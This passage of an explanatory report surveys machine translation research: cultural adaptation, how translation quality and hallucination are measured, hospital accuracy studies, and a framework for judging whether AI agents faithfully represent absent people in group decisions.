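Yuan, Ye and colleagues measured the two qualities separately in *Culture-Aware Machine Translation in Large Language Models* (2026). They collected 1,470 sentences with culture-specific terms from classic novels and their published translations, covering 12 translation directions among English, Spanish, Japanese, Chinese and Russian.

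Twenty-two systems translated them, and GPT-5-nano, a small language model, scored the output from 1 to 7 on five criteria. These included fidelity (preserving the literal meaning and content), cultural adaptation (making culture-specific terms suit the new readers while keeping their core), and naturalness (fluency). In a check on samples from each translation direction, the model's rankings agreed only moderately with those of two professional bilingual annotators, but the annotators agreed with each other about as much.

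Systems that did well on fidelity also did well on cultural adaptation. Without special instructions, GPT-4o scored 5.10 on fidelity and 5.17 on adaptation, while the much smaller Llama-3-8B scored 3.51 and 4.14. The follow-up by Van Doren and colleagues found the same pattern, with GPT-5 highest and Aya Expanse 8B lowest on both faithful content and suitability to the audience. But this comparison mostly separates strong models from weak ones, and does not measure what a single model loses when someone asks it to adapt more.

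Yuan and colleagues tested that too. They gave 12 model configurations a "communicative" instruction, to write naturally and suit the new reader, and a "semantic" instruction, to stay close to the original. Averaging their published scores gives these changes from the default:

| Instruction | Fidelity | Cultural adaptation | Naturalness |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Communicative | −0.10 | 0.00 | +0.14 |
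| Semantic | 0.00 | −0.01 | −0.13 |

There is a small trade-off between fidelity and naturalness. The communicative instruction made 11 of the 12 configurations more natural and 10 less faithful, but on average it barely changed cultural adaptation. The semantic instruction made translations stiffer without making them more faithful. This is probably because the models already stayed close to the original by default, as the researchers found when they compared the wording of the outputs.

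The scoring rules partly explain why cultural fit lowered scores so little. They let GPT-5-nano give any widely accepted translation of a term full marks for adaptation, and they also reward keeping the original's cultural core, so a translation can often satisfy both criteria. The averages also combine hundreds of sentences that involve no conflict with a few where conflict is unavoidable. A drop of 0.10 is therefore compatible with an occasional error as serious as the invented admission in the Japanese email.

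Many bad translations also involve no trade-off. Models often picked the right translation of a cultural term in multiple-choice questions but then failed to use it when translating the sentence.

### The case against adaptation

The American translation theorist Lawrence Venuti would distrust a high score for cultural fit. In *The Translator's Invisibility*, he distinguishes domestication, which makes a foreign text read as though its author had written it in the reader's language, from foreignisation, which keeps some of its strangeness. Venuti argues that publishers and reviewers of English translations prize fluency, so translators replace unfamiliar customs and forms with familiar ones. Readers then forget they are reading a translation and mistake their own culture's assumptions for the author's. Because English is so dominant, this happens to foreign writers repeatedly, and English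 readers rarely meet anyone who seems to think differently.

Yuan and colleagues name Venuti as the theoretical source of their cultural adaptation score. This is odd because Venuti is the best-known critic of domestication, and their own example of good adaptation, replacing Cao Cao with the devil, is domestication.

A literal translation can mislead. A manager who reads "It is possible" learns nothing about Japan and gets the wrong idea about his employee. Readers also tend to hold strangeness in a personal message against its sender. Someone reading a foreign novel expects unfamiliar manners, but a supervisor who gets a blunt email may conclude that the employee is rude.

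Both arguments have merit, and they conflict less than they seem to, because a literal translation does not always show readers that a convention is foreign. "It is possible" hides the Japanese convention as completely as "I'm afraid it won't be ready" does. Berger and Nord's invented word for "pre-wedding" comes closer to what Venuti wanted, because readers can see at once that the custom is not their own. A short note could do the same in an email.

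The right amount of adaptation also depends on how long the relationship will last. A tourist asking for directions loses little if an app makes her sound like a local. But if software adapted every message between two colleagues who write to each other daily for years, they would never learn each other's habits, and each might be surprised by the other's manners when they spoke without it.

### Who decides what a speaker's culture is

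The Portuguese-speaking tenant might come from Lisbon, São Paulo or Luanda, and she might have lived in London for 20 years. Software that adapts her messages has to rely on an assumption about her culture, and the language she writes in is the easiest clue.

Language models may make such assumptions without anyone asking them to. Tenzer and colleagues cite earlier research in which models expressed different values when researchers put the same questions in different languages. Recent tests complicate this finding:

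- *Stated country.* *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?* (2026) compares prompts in English and in users' native languages, with and without a statement of the user's country. Naming the country shifted all three models strongly towards collectivist values. Writing in the native language as well pushed Claude further that way, but Gemini moved in the opposite direction.
- *Chinese and English.* *Beyond Instrumental and Substitutive Paradigms* (2026) reports mixed results. When models produced landscapes, the prompt's language had some of the effects that cultural psychology would predict, but when they interpreted scenes the results contradicted the prediction.
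- *Arabic and English.* *Calibrated to Whom?* (2026) examines a system called JEV. When nobody told it whose views to give, its answers were closer to those of its American personas than its Saudi ones in 15 of 16 combinations of set-up and language.

So the language of a prompt can influence the values a model expresses, but not reliably enough to predict them. These tests also don't measure how politely a model writes. As Tenzer and colleagues point out, a model might endorse hierarchy in a questionnaire and still write a blunt email.

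Telling a model which culture to use does not reliably make its answers fit that culture. *The American Ghost in the Machine* (2025) compares eight models' answers with the psychologist Geert Hofstede's survey-based national scores on dimensions such as individualism. Naming the country brought the answers 19% closer to the scores for Japan and 22% closer for India, but moved them 14% further away for France and 4% further for Iran.

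Dang, Kieu and Masud (2026), in *Scenario-based Probing and Steering Cultural Values in Large Language Models*, adjusted three models along one dimension of cultural values and found that they also shifted along another. A finer control, such as a "more traditional" setting, could therefore change more than its user intended.

Even an accurate national average can misrepresent a person. The etiquette prompt in the Japanese experiment described Japan as a hierarchical, collectivist country where people avoid direct refusals. A translator that applied this description to a Japanese engineer known for her frankness could soften her objections so much that her colleagues miss them.

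Native speakers also disagree with each other about their own culture. In Van Doren and colleagues' study, agreement between raters was 0.45 overall and 0.31 on puns, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. In the pilot, one Mandarin evaluator rejected "Guanggun Jie" as a translation of "Singles' Day" because *guanggun* is impolite slang for a single man, although "Guanggun Jie" is a common name for the festival in China.

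Tenzer and colleagues suggest that translation tools offer visible cultural profiles, such as "Japanese workplace" or "US workplace". This is better than a hidden guess, because the user can see the assumption and reject it. But asking about the relationship would often be more useful than asking about nationality. Japanese speakers choose honorifics according to rank and familiarity, so a translation tool can get much of the information it needs by asking "Is he your boss?" The sender should also have the final say over how polite she sounds, since the recipient will judge her by it.

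### Disagreements that translation cannot fix

Two people can understand each other perfectly and still disagree about how to live. *CC-MEDIATION* (Lee, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests whether language models can mediate such conflicts. In one example, Ryan from Cyprus and Mia from Singapore argue about what makes a good neighbour, and the mediator redirects them to their shared wish for a pleasant place to live.

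The researchers had GPT-4o-mini write 1,661 English dialogues from scenarios based on differences between countries in the World Values Survey. They measured success on a six-stage scale devised by Milton Bennett, a scholar of intercultural communication. People at the lowest stages overlook cultural differences, treat them as threats or play them down. People at the higher stages accept other views as equally valid and eventually learn to move between cultures.

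Six models read 158 of these dialogues and chose the turn at which a mediator should step in. Their accuracy ranged from 11% to 36%, compared with 17% for random guessing among the six possible turns. Five of them usually chose too early a turn. Given the correct turn, the models produced interventions that moved the listener up by roughly 0.7 to 1.4 stages, averaged over the rest of the conversation, compared with 1.6 for the interventions supplied with the dataset.

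Extra training on the dialogues raised the timing accuracy of three small models to between 92% and 98%. Gains that large may come partly from regularities in how the software inserted the conflicts. The six models were small or already old when the study appeared, so newer ones may do better.

A deeper problem is how success was measured. Another language model assigned the stages by reading what each speaker said after the intervention, and Lee and colleagues acknowledge that a speaker who sounds accepting may only be saving face or avoiding a quarrel. The same politeness that hides a Japanese refusal could therefore be scored as progress.

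Acceptance is also different from understanding. Six people rated 30 interventions on whether they would come to see the other view as "real, legitimate, and equally valid", and their ratings correlated with the automatic score at 0.64. The correlation fell to 0.37 when the question was whether the intervention had helped the two speakers understand each other. An intervention that helps a speaker understand the other side, but leaves her thinking it is wrong, gets little credit on this scale, though the mediator may have served her well.

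Lee and colleagues try to avoid stereotypes by applying the stages to individual remarks rather than to people or countries. They also warn against using the scale to suppress legitimate disagreement by calling it ethnocentric (judging others by the standards of one's own culture).

Cultural explanations can have that effect even without a mediator. If an app told the landlord that "Isto não fica assim" is a common expression in Portuguese, he might attribute the tenant's anger to national temperament and miss the threat.

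## How translation errors are measured

Most methods of measuring translation are better suited to a company choosing a system, which wants to know how often it goes wrong over thousands of texts. They are less useful to the Portuguese tenant, who wants to know whether one letter gives the right month. A system with an excellent average can still get that month wrong and cost her the deposit.

### Errors marked by people

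Under Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM), someone who reads both languages marks each faulty stretch of a translation, names the type of error and grades its severity. *From Handcrafted Features to LLMs* (2024) lists seven broad types: terminology, accuracy, linguistic conventions, style, local conventions such as date formats, suitability for the audience, and design. Each severity carries penalty points, and a common version of the formula is:

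Score = 100 × (1 − penalty points ÷ number of words)

Published versions of MQM scoring assign one point to a minor error and five to a major one, but their weights for critical errors vary. *LQM* (2026) uses 25 points and traces its weights to the original MQM equation of 2014. *Are Large Language Models State-of-the-art Quality Estimators for Machine Translation* (2024) gives 10 as MQM's suggested weight. *Unify word-level and span-level tasks* (2023), an entry in an annual contest at the Conference on Machine Translation (WMT), also uses 10. *Experts, Errors, and Context* (2021) drops the critical category because its definition often depends on context, and assigns 25 points to passages too garbled to analyse.

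Suppose one translator makes ten minor errors in a 250-word letter. Another makes only one error in a 2,500-word medicine leaflet, but it is leaving the "not" out of "do not take with alcohol".

| Translation | Penalty points | Score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Letter, ten minor errors | 10 | 96 |
| Leaflet, one critical error at 25 points | 25 | 99 |
| Leaflet, one critical error at 10 points | 10 | 99.6 |
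| Leaflet, if the rater calls the error major | 5 | 99.8 |

The dangerous leaflet scores higher under every weighting because the formula divides the penalty by length, which spreads the one missing word's penalty over 2,499 harmless words. The leaflet would score below 96 only if the penalty for the error were more than 100 points. Averaging over documents reduces the effect of the error further. If 999 other leaflets are perfect, the whole set scores 99.999.

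A hospital would learn more from a separate count of critical errors. But somebody has to decide which errors are critical, and that depends on how the reader will use the text. A wrong month in the tenant's account of her holiday is trivial, while the same mistake in her offer could leave her without a home for weeks.

Raters' instructions can blur the distinction further. The instructions in *Error Span Annotation* (2024) define a major error as one that seriously changes the meaning, makes the text difficult to read or reduces its usability. A translation that reverses an instruction could therefore lose the same five points as one that is hard to read. In *Evaluating LLM-Based Translation of a Low-Resource Technical Language* (2026), a study of the ancient physician Galen's Greek, at least two experts tagged every passage and then met to resolve disagreements about error type and severity.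 They did this for 60 passages, but few projects would have the resources to do it for thousands.

Even careful raters see only the text. They can confirm that "March" matches "março", but not that the tenant meant to say May.

### What the WMT contests found

WMT's main contest has replaced MQM with a quicker method, error span annotation (ESA), according to *Large Language Models as Annotators for Machine Translation Quality Estimation* (2026). Raters mark errors without naming their types, then score the passage from 0 to 100.

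*WMT 2025 Machine Translation Benchmark* (Dranch, 2025) reports that the 2025 contest was the largest so far, with 16 languages and up to 36 models. Google's Gemini 2.5 had the most wins in the human evaluation, and an OpenAI model came second. Specialised translation engines such as Google Translate and DeepL scored below the large language models on every task.

As translation systems improve, raters find it harder to tell them apart. *Refined Assessment for Translation Evaluation* (Popov et al., 2025) re-examined eight systems from an earlier WMT contest. WMT's own ratings, which used ESA, left seven of the eight in a statistical tie. The researchers' raters separated the eight into six groups using ESA and seven using a new protocol called RATE. Since ESA did nearly as well as RATE this time, the way an evaluation is run may matter more than the form that raters fill in. The paper also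 found that machine translations now beat the human reference on accuracy, though different scoring methods ranked the systems in contradictory orders.

To address this problem, the organisers of the 2026 contest planned to have people compare competing translations directly. They also promised human ratings for every system, so automatic scores would no longer eliminate the weaker entries first (WMT, 2026).

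### Comparison with a reference translation

Human rating is slow, so developers use software for most of their testing. The older programs compare only the wording of a translation with that of a reference translation. BLEU, introduced in 2002, counts shared words and short phrases, while chrF compares sequences of characters. These scores are quick to compute, but they can be low for a good paraphrase and high for a leaflet that drops "not", because all its other words match.

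Learned metrics are designed to compare meanings. COMET, a widely used example, is a neural network that takes in the original, the translation and the reference. Its developers trained it to predict the scores people had given other translations. It can recognise that "give back" and "return" mean the same thing. But *IndicQE-APE* (2026) points out that COMET produces only a single number, which doesn't show where the mistake is. Newer metrics such as xCOMET also mark the suspect words.

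A faulty reference can also distort these programs' rankings. *REBEAL* (2026) ranks nine translation systems using clean references, then repeats the ranking with seven kinds of deliberately damaged ones. Five kinds of damage changed the order of at most two of the 36 pairs of systems. Swapping entities, such as names, reversed eight pairs under both chrF and BERTScore, which compares words by meaning, but only two or three under the learned metrics xCOMET and MetricX. References in the wrong language changed the learned metrics' rankings but barely affected chrF's.

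So learned metrics handle a wrong name better, but a bad reference could still lead a buyer to choose the worse system. References are also becoming less independent of machine translation. WMT says any references in its 2026 evaluation task are machine translations that people have corrected or software has selected.

### Scores without a reference

The tenant's letter has no reference translation, because if she had a reliable English version, she would send that. Quality estimation is meant for this situation because it uses only the original and the translation. CometKiwi, a relative of COMET, learns from human ratings in the same way but doesn't use a reference. According to *Large Language Models as Annotators for Machine Translation Quality Estimation*, such programs now perform as well as metrics that use a reference.

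Quality estimation is therefore the most practical automatic check for a conversation. An app could score each sentence and warn the tenant before sending a doubtful one. A high score would not guarantee that the month was translated correctly, because the program is trained to predict an overall rating, which one wrong word may barely change.

The scores also become less useful once developers optimise for them. Some systems generate many translations of each sentence and keep the one that a quality-estimation program scores highest. This can select better translations, but it also selects ones with errors the program misses, so a similar program will overrate the system. *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* (2025) therefore warned that its automatic results might favour such systems, and deferred to the human ratings.

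### Language models as judges

A model judge, a language model that scores another model's output, can imitate a human rater. *Are Large Reasoning Models Good Translation Evaluators?* (2025) describes the widely used GEMBA-MQM method, which gives a GPT model three worked examples and asks it to list errors with their severities. Software can then add up the penalties. The list is more useful to the tenant than a score alone because it shows which words to question.

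*Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems* (Lavie, 2025) reported that large language models were good at ranking whole translation systems, but reference-based metrics beat them on individual passages. Every method struggled to find errors without also marking correct text as wrong. A model can rank systems well and still be unreliable about a single letter because random misjudgements cancel out over thousands of sentences.

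Newer judges may have closed part of that gap. *Beyond Prompts* (2026) introduces a family of judges called ORBIT and reports that the best version locates errors as well as experts do at about a twentieth of the cost. The tests covered six translation directions, including English to Russian, all between widely used languages. Machine Translate's *WMT26*, the programme for the 2026 conference, lists findings on automatic evaluation whose title includes the conclusion that "compact open models are competitive quality evaluators". If that holds up, a phone might be able to run a useful check without sending a private message to another company.

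Automated judges may also favour certain styles of translation. In *FACET at WMT 2026 Automated Translation Quality Evaluation Task*, Kim, Park and Kim (2026) had their judge rank the year's entries. Machine translations that people had corrected came first, with an average rank of 1.3, while translations that people had written from scratch averaged 13.3. The corrected versions may be more polished, or the judge may rank translations higher when they stay close to the original's structure. The researchers say that only human ratings can separate these explanations. If the second is right, such a judge might rank "This doesn't stay like this" above "You haven't heard the last of this", although only the longer version conveys the tenant's threat.

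A judge can also make the same mistakes as the translator. If a model translates "caução" in the letter as "bail", it may also accept "bail" when it checks the translation. A judge from a different developer is less likely to repeat the mistake, though both models may have been trained on largely the same text.

### Back-translation

The tenant can't read English, but she can have the English letter translated back into Portuguese and read that. If it has "maio" where she wrote "março", she knows something went wrong. Back-translation is the only one of these checks that gives her the result in words she can judge herself.

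Back-translation fails when the second translation undoes the first one's mistake. Suppose a woman writes in Portuguese that she can move out in March if her deposit is returned, and the app writes, "I can get out in March if the bail comes back." In Portuguese, "get out" can become "sair", which also means "move out", and "bail" can become "caução", which also means "deposit", so she may see her own sentence again and approve it. Back-translation can also make a correct English translation look wrong by introducing an error in the Portuguese. Using a different system to translate back makes a shared mistake less likely, but "caução" is a legitimate translation of "bail", so even a perfect second system could hide the problem.

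*Frontier AI models score worse than a coin flip on grammar* (2026), a press release from RWS, a company that sells language services, describes a comparison of 70 models in 30 languages. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did best overall at translating English sentences into another language and back, but it did worse than random guessing at judging whether Fijian sentences were grammatical. Although its overall lead in translation may not hold for Fijian, a good round-trip translation doesn't prove that a model knows the other language.

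*Can We Triage LLM Translation Errors in Classical Texts Without Human References?* (2026) combines back-translation with a model judge's scores and disagreements between translations to decide which passages a person should review first. The texts are in Pali, an ancient Indian language.

### Can the recipient act on it?

A more direct test is to give someone the translation and see whether they can use it. After the landlord reads the tenant's letter, an evaluator could ask him when she will leave, on what condition, and how much money she expects. If he answers all three questions correctly, he has the information he needs, even if the English is clumsy.

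In *Data extraction from machine-translated versus original language randomized trial reports*, Balk, Chung and colleagues (2013) had fluent readers extract data from 50 medical trial reports, ten in each of five languages. Researchers who did not know the language then tried to extract the same data from Google Translate's English versions. They also extracted data from ten reports originally in English, so that the comparison could allow for the mistakes people make without any translation.

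Such tests detect serious errors without penalizing harmless ones, but only if a question covers the error. Questions about dates and money would not reveal that a courteous request had become rude. Readers can also guess the right answer from context, which makes a translation look better than it is. Someone who understands the original has to write the answer key, so the tenant can't run the full test alone. But she can ask the landlord to confirm the date and the sum in figures, which she can read without an app.

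### Hallucination

A hallucination in translation is content with no basis in the original. *HalOmi*, by Dale, Voita and colleagues, distinguishes it from an omission, which leaves out something the original contains. A hallucination rate therefore doesn't measure how often a system drops a word such as "not".

*Challenging Multilingual LLMs* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) uses a broader definition that also covers failures to follow the instruction to translate. It counts text left in the original language, text in the wrong language, meaningless repetition and invented information. A reader will usually notice the first three, but invented information is harder to spot. In one example, "So I got a Sky Q Mini Box for upstairs" became a Chinese sentence in which the speaker had bought the box on Tmall, an online marketplace.

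The study tested 17 models and found rates from 33% to 84%. Voss (2026), in *AI Translation Hallucination Hits 60%, Risks Patients*, presents 33% to nearly 60% as the rate at which language models hallucinate when they translate. That is a misreading, because of how Wu and colleagues chose the test sentences:

1. They collected about 4 million English sentences for translation into 11 widely used languages.
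2. Four models translated every sentence, producing about 16 million translations.
3. Three other models judged the results, and a translation went forward if at least two of them called it a hallucination.
4. Five professional linguists reviewed those candidates, which left 5,435 confirmed cases.
5. All 17 models then translated the English sentences behind those cases.

The test used only sentences that at least one strong model had already failed on, so GPT-4o-mini's 33% is its failure rate on unusually difficult sentences. The confirmed cases make up about 0.03% of the original 16 million translations, or one in 3,000.

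That figure is probably too low, because it leaves out any hallucination that two of the three judges missed. Wu and colleagues report that the judges agreed with the linguists on 94% to 100% of cases, depending on the type. But they checked only cases the judges had already flagged, so this doesn't measure how many the judges missed. Two of the judges, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, were also among the 17 models tested and had two of the three lowest hallucination rates. They may have been lenient with their own translations.

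The rate also varied with text length. It was highest, at about 0.24% (one in 400), for texts under 50 characters, lowest for texts of 100 to 499 characters, and higher again for longer texts. Many messages people send through translation apps are very short, so their risk may be several times the average. The study covers only translation out of English, by models from 2024 and 2025.

### Evidence from hospitals

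In medicine, reviewers can ask whether a mistranslation would harm a patient. Several studies have done this for discharge instructions, which tell patients how to look after themselves at home. In *A Pragmatic Assessment of Google Translate for Emergency Department Instructions*, Taira and colleagues (2021) had local community volunteers assess the translations and compared the results with an earlier study by Khoong and colleagues that used professional translators. *Beyond translation*, a review of AI interpreting in health care, reports a 2025 study in which Kong and colleagues also tested GPT-4. The table gives the share of translations each study judged accurate.

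| Study | System | Spanish | Chinese | Other languages |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Khoong and colleagues | Google Translate | 92% | 81% | |
| Taira and colleagues | Google Translate | 94% | 82% | Farsi 67.5%, Armenian 55% |
| Kong and colleagues | GPT-4 | over 90% | over 90% | Russian about 89% |
| Kong and colleagues | Google Translate | over 90% | over 90% | Russian about 80% |

The volunteers' ratings of Spanish and Chinese translations almost matched the professionals'. This is encouraging for hospitals that need a cheap way to check translations in a new language, though the two groups rated different translations.

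Most inaccuracies were not dangerous. Khoong and colleagues found potential harm in 2% of the Spanish translations and 8% of the Chinese, and concluded that Google Translate could supplement written English instructions if it came with a warning. Kong and colleagues found potentially harmful errors in up to 6% of instruction sets in the languages where the systems did worse.

A patient needs the whole sheet to be right. If each sentence has a 90% chance of being accurate and errors are independent, a sheet of 20 sentences has only a 12% chance of containing no errors. Real errors tend to cluster in difficult sentences, so the true figure is probably higher. *Evaluating the Accuracy of Google Translate for Diabetes Education Material* found that "Stop smoking" got full marks in both Spanish and Chinese, while sentences at a higher reading level had errors more often. A hospital could therefore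 improve its translations by simplifying its English.

The same pilot study included professional translators. The Chinese translator was much more accurate than Google, but the Spanish translator was not significantly better, and one of their sentences could have harmed patients. A fair comparison must also consider what happens without the software. *Beyond translation* notes that interpreters are often scarce, late or expensive, and cites evidence that any language assistance improves patients' understanding and adherence compared with improvised efforts. It also reports that patients often find even imperfect AI interpreting reassuring, while clinicians worry about errors and lost nuance.

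All these results concern translation out of English. There is less evidence about translation into English, which a doctor may need to understand a patient. Taylor, Crichton and colleagues (2015), in *A prospective observational study of machine translation software*, used two programs to translate a health questionnaire into English from 24 languages. Only six of the 48 translations were acceptable, all of them from Google Translate. The study predates the widespread use of language models for translation, so we can infer little from it about current systems. Translation into English is also not always the harder direction. Slator's *Machine Translation Hallucination* describes a 2023 paper that found hallucinations more common in translation out of English.

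### Languages with little training data

The 2023 paper that Slator describes also found more hallucinations in translations into languages with little online text for models to learn from. Tools for checking translations are also less reliable in these languages, because learned metrics need human ratings to learn from. *IndicQE-APE* cites a study of five Indian languages in which automatic metrics agreed only weakly with human judgement. Lavie likewise reports that working reliably across diverse languages was still a major challenge for evaluation systems in 2025. Speakers of these languages are therefore more likely to get a bad translation without being warned about it.

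RWS says that translation quality in languages with little data has roughly doubled across the models it tested, though large gaps remain in the hardest languages. In *Machine Translation Hallucination Detection for Low and High Resource Languages* (2024), general language models detected hallucinations better than a specialised detector in five of eight translation directions involving languages with little data.

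Having plenty of data for a language does not always prevent hallucinations either. Among the 11 widely used languages in Wu and colleagues' study, Portuguese had the most confirmed hallucinations, with 1,025, while Chinese had 51. Models often wrote Spanish or another related language instead of Portuguese.

Arabic is widely used too, and a mistranslation from it led to an arrest. In October 2017, the Israeli newspaper Haaretz reported that police had detained a Palestinian construction worker over a Facebook post. He had written "good morning" in Arabic beside a photograph of himself with a bulldozer, and Facebook's software translated the greeting into Hebrew as "attack them". No Arabic-speaking officer read the post before the arrest, and the police questioned him for several hours before they realised the mistake.

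## When an agent stands in faithfully for a person

Someone who reads both languages can check a translation against the original. A representative often has no original, because the person it represents is absent and nobody knows exactly what she would have said. Suppose the Portuguese tenant and four others with the same landlord arrange a meeting about hiring a solicitor together. She has to work that evening, so she sends an AI representative.

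An agent could be faithful to the person it represents by saying what she would have said, or by bringing about the outcome that her own participation would have brought about. In *Language Agents as Digital Representatives in Collective Decision-Making* (February 2025), Jarrett, Pîslar and colleagues at Google DeepMind argue for the second definition. The paper concerns group decisions, in which a decision mechanism, such as a secret ballot or a mediator that drafts a joint statement, turns the participants' contributions into an outcome.

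### Why copying is the wrong test

A perfect copy of the tenant would be just as likely as she is to say any given thing in any situation. Jarrett and colleagues train their agents to imitate people, but they think imitation is both too strong and too weak a test of whether an agent represents someone.

The test is too strong because much of what people say makes no difference to the result. If the meeting ends in a show of hands, it hardly matters whether the tenant would have said "I'm in favour" or "Count me in". An agent that always uses the first phrase doesn't copy her exactly, but it would be odd to call it unfaithful. Ideally the test would compare only the parts of a message that matter, but there is seldom a clean way to separate them in advance.

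Copying is too weak a standard because small differences can grow as a conversation continues. The agent might make a slightly sharper remark than the person it represents would have made, offend a neighbour, and end up in an argument that she would never have started. If the agent has a 95% chance of responding as she would at each turn, and the turns are independent, it has only about a 60% chance of matching her for ten turns. This objection doesn't apply to an exact copy, which can't drift and passes every test that Jarrett and colleagues propose.

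*The Deliberative Deficit* (2026) reports a small pilot in which language models playing assigned personas deliberated in groups. The personas started with more diverse views than people in comparable groups, scoring 27.7 on the paper's measure against about 18.8. When people deliberate, their preferences tend to converge while the considerations behind them stay fairly stable. The models instead came to agree more about considerations, and their preferences did not converge. The pilot covered only three topics and two models, but it suggests that agents can start with a realistic range of opinions and still change their minds in an unrealistic way.

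### Three kinds of equivalence

Jarrett and colleagues define three versions of representational equivalence. Let π* be the participants' behavior when they all attend in person, and π their behavior when an agent replaces one or more of them. Each gives the probability of every set of remarks u in every situation x. The mechanism τ then determines the next situation, x′.

The second version needs a way to look at one step of the process. Take any rule Q that assigns a score to a situation and the remarks people make in it. The score to expect one step ahead is:

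(BQ)(x, u) = the average of Q(x′, u′)

Here τ selects the next situation x′, and π selects the remarks u′ that people make there. B is called a Bellman operator.

| Version | Condition | What the tenant's agent must do |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Copy | π and π* give every u the same probability in every x | Be as likely as she is to make any remark |
| Equivalence at each step | BQ is the same under π and π*, for every τ and Q in chosen sets | Leave every score unchanged after each step |
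| Equivalence of outcomes | Applying B once for each step of the process gives the same result under π and π*, for every τ and Q in chosen sets | Produce the same expected payoff by the end |

Every copy is equivalent at each step, because identical behaviour produces identical averages. Every agent that is equivalent at each step also produces equivalent outcomes, as long as applying B to a score in the chosen set always gives another score in that set. The result of each step is then a score that the next step also preserves.

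An agent can produce equivalent outcomes without being equivalent to the person at each step. Suppose the final payoff depends on how the tenant votes but never on her reasons. An agent that votes yes exactly as often as she would, but always gives the same stock reason, produces equivalent outcomes. If we add a score that is 0 for the stock reason and 1 for any other, the agent always scores 0 and the tenant sometimes scores 1, so the two are not equivalent at each step.

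Jarrett and colleagues prefer equivalence of outcomes because it gives an agent the most freedom to differ from the person in ways that don't affect the result.

### Measuring the gap

Few agents will be exactly equivalent to anyone, so the paper also defines a measure of how far an agent falls short:

Representativity(π*, π) = max L( E[Q(ω) | π*, τ], E[Q(ω) | π, τ] ), over all τ in 𝒯 and Q in 𝒬

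| Symbol | Meaning |
| --- | --- |
| π* | How the participants behave when they all attend in person |
| π | How they behave when an agent replaces one or more of them |
| τ and 𝒯 | A decision mechanism, and the set of mechanisms under consideration |
| ω | The outcome, such as the result of a vote |
| Q and 𝒬 | A payoff function, which gives the value of an outcome to each participant, and the set of such functions under consideration |
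| E[ … ] | The expected payoff, averaged over the outcomes that the behaviour and mechanism could produce |
| L | A measure of the difference between the two sets of payoffs |
| max | The largest difference for any mechanism and payoff function in the two sets |

The name is confusing, because a perfect representative scores 0 and a higher score is worse.

Suppose the solicitor would charge each tenant €100 and would certainly recover the Portuguese tenant's €1,200 deposit, so hiring the solicitor is worth €1,100 to her. Voting for herself, she would vote yes and explain that the landlord kept a previous tenant's deposit over the same carpet stain. Her representative also votes yes, but says only that she is fed up with the landlord. Of the other four tenants, one plans to vote yes and three plan to vote no. One of those three would switch to yes if he heard about the previous tenant.

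| Mechanism | If she attends | If the agent attends | Difference in her payoff |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Secret ballot without discussion | Proposal fails 2–3 | Proposal fails 2–3 | €0 |
| Everyone's reasons published before the vote | Proposal passes 3–2 | Proposal fails 2–3 | €1,100 |

If we count only her payoff, the agent is a perfect representative when 𝒯 contains just the secret ballot, but the score is €1,100 when 𝒯 contains both mechanisms. The reasons would also matter if the meeting voted separately on each ground for a claim, because an agent that reached her conclusion for different reasons would then cast different votes.

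Published reasons can matter even when they change no votes. Her neighbours may treat her differently after reading that she is fed up with the landlord, but this affects the formula's result only if the payoff function includes her relations with them.

The formula also measures how far the agent's results differ from those she would have got herself, even if the agent's are better. If she would have argued badly and lost the vote, an agent that won it for her would also have a gap of €1,100. It might have served her interests well, but by this definition it would not have represented her. The formula compares averages, so a guaranteed €600 counts the same as an even chance of €1,200 or nothing, unless one of the payoff functions accounts for risk.

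### A mechanism that ignores her

Suppose the landlord invites comments on his deposit policy, but he has already decided and won't read them. The tenant's agent would score a perfect 0 even if it asked him to keep the tenant's money, because no comment can change the outcome.

Taking the worst case over several mechanisms solves part of this problem. If 𝒯 also includes a landlord who reads comments and acts on them, the agent that offers him her money fails, even if it passes with a landlord who ignores them.

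But somebody has to choose the set of mechanisms. If every mechanism in it ignores her, the worst case is still 0. If the set is too wide, the test becomes almost as strict as copying, because somebody could devise a mechanism that depends on any given habit of phrasing, such as a prize for saying "Count me in". Jarrett and colleagues prove that equivalence at each step allows only exact copies if it must hold for all possible mechanisms and scores. Equivalence of outcomes can in principle remain looser, but only for differences in wording that never affect a payoff, and a wide enough set leaves few of those.

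They adapted their definition from research on how software agents plan. *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2020) examines when a simplified model of an environment is good enough for planning. There too, each extra requirement rules out more models, and if the test covers every possible plan and every way of scoring it, only a perfect model can pass.

A sensible set for the tenant would contain mechanisms she might realistically face, including a ballot, an open discussion and a mediator's draft. But she might still be angry that her agent, speaking in her name, told the landlord to keep her money, even if he never read the message. An outcome-based test can count this only if it treats the record of what the agent said as part of the outcome. It seems better to also check the wording of anything that goes on record as her view.

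### Replacing people in a debate

Jarrett and colleagues tested their idea with data from an earlier project on AI mediation, best known for a mediator called the Habermas Machine. Groups of three to five people in the United Kingdom had debated political questions in four stages:

1. Each participant read a question, such as whether the government should spend more on science, and wrote an opinion.
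2. A mediator, a language model with 70 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts), drafted a consensus statement.
3. Each participant wrote a critique of the draft.
4. The mediator used the critiques to revise it.

The participants did not see each other's opinions or critiques. The data covered 1,662 of these debates, which the paper calls episodes, with 2,290 participants and 6,872 written opinions and critiques.

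The agents replaced people only at the third stage. Each agent received the question, the draft, the person's opinion on the question, and what that person had written in other debates. The researchers trained one model with 1 billion parameters and another with 30 billion to predict the real critiques of 1,828 participants. They then tested the models on the other 462 participants, using questions the models had not seen.

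In one debate about a wealth tax, a participant supported the tax but worried that a severe one would drive rich people abroad. The trained 30-billion-parameter model expressed both views. The trained 1-billion-parameter model only agreed with the draft. Without the training, the smaller model opposed the tax and cited £45 billion in expected revenue, which the participant had not mentioned.

The researchers then had the mediator revise its drafts using the agents' critiques and compared the results with revisions based on the participants' own critiques. A separate model estimated how strongly each participant would agree with each statement. Untrained agents lowered the estimated agreement significantly, whether they replaced one participant or the whole group, while trained agents lowered it little or not at all.

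A model judge also compared the statements. When an agent replaced one participant, the results differed little between agents, and even the untrained 1-billion-parameter model came within 13% of the result for real critiques. When agents replaced everyone, that gap grew to 30%, and the trained 30-billion-parameter model did notably better than the others.

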